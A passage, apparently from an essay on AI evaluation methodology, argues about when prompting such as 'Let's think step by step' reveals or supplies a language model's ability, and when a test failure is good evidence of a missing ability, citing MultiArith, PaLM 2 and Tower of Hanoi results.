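The distinction would be an empty excuse if the prompt could supply the missing competence. An explicit algorithm might do that, but "Let's think step by step" contains nothing about Megan's candy or any other MultiArith problem. It only led text-davinci-002 to write out its steps. The model could solve most of these problems that way but few when it had to answer at once, and both results are facts about its ability. The reply does hold against the broader claim that the model could do this arithmetic however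 someone asked, since it scored only 17.7% without the phrase.

A failure is better evidence that a model lacks an ability when the tester has ruled out other likely causes. PaLM 2's near-zero score on "nothing follows" was partly due to the test method, since the model reached that answer much more often through yes-or-no questions. The Tower of Hanoi failures at eight disks are harder to attribute to the test method, because the models made moves that would still have been illegal under a higher output limit.
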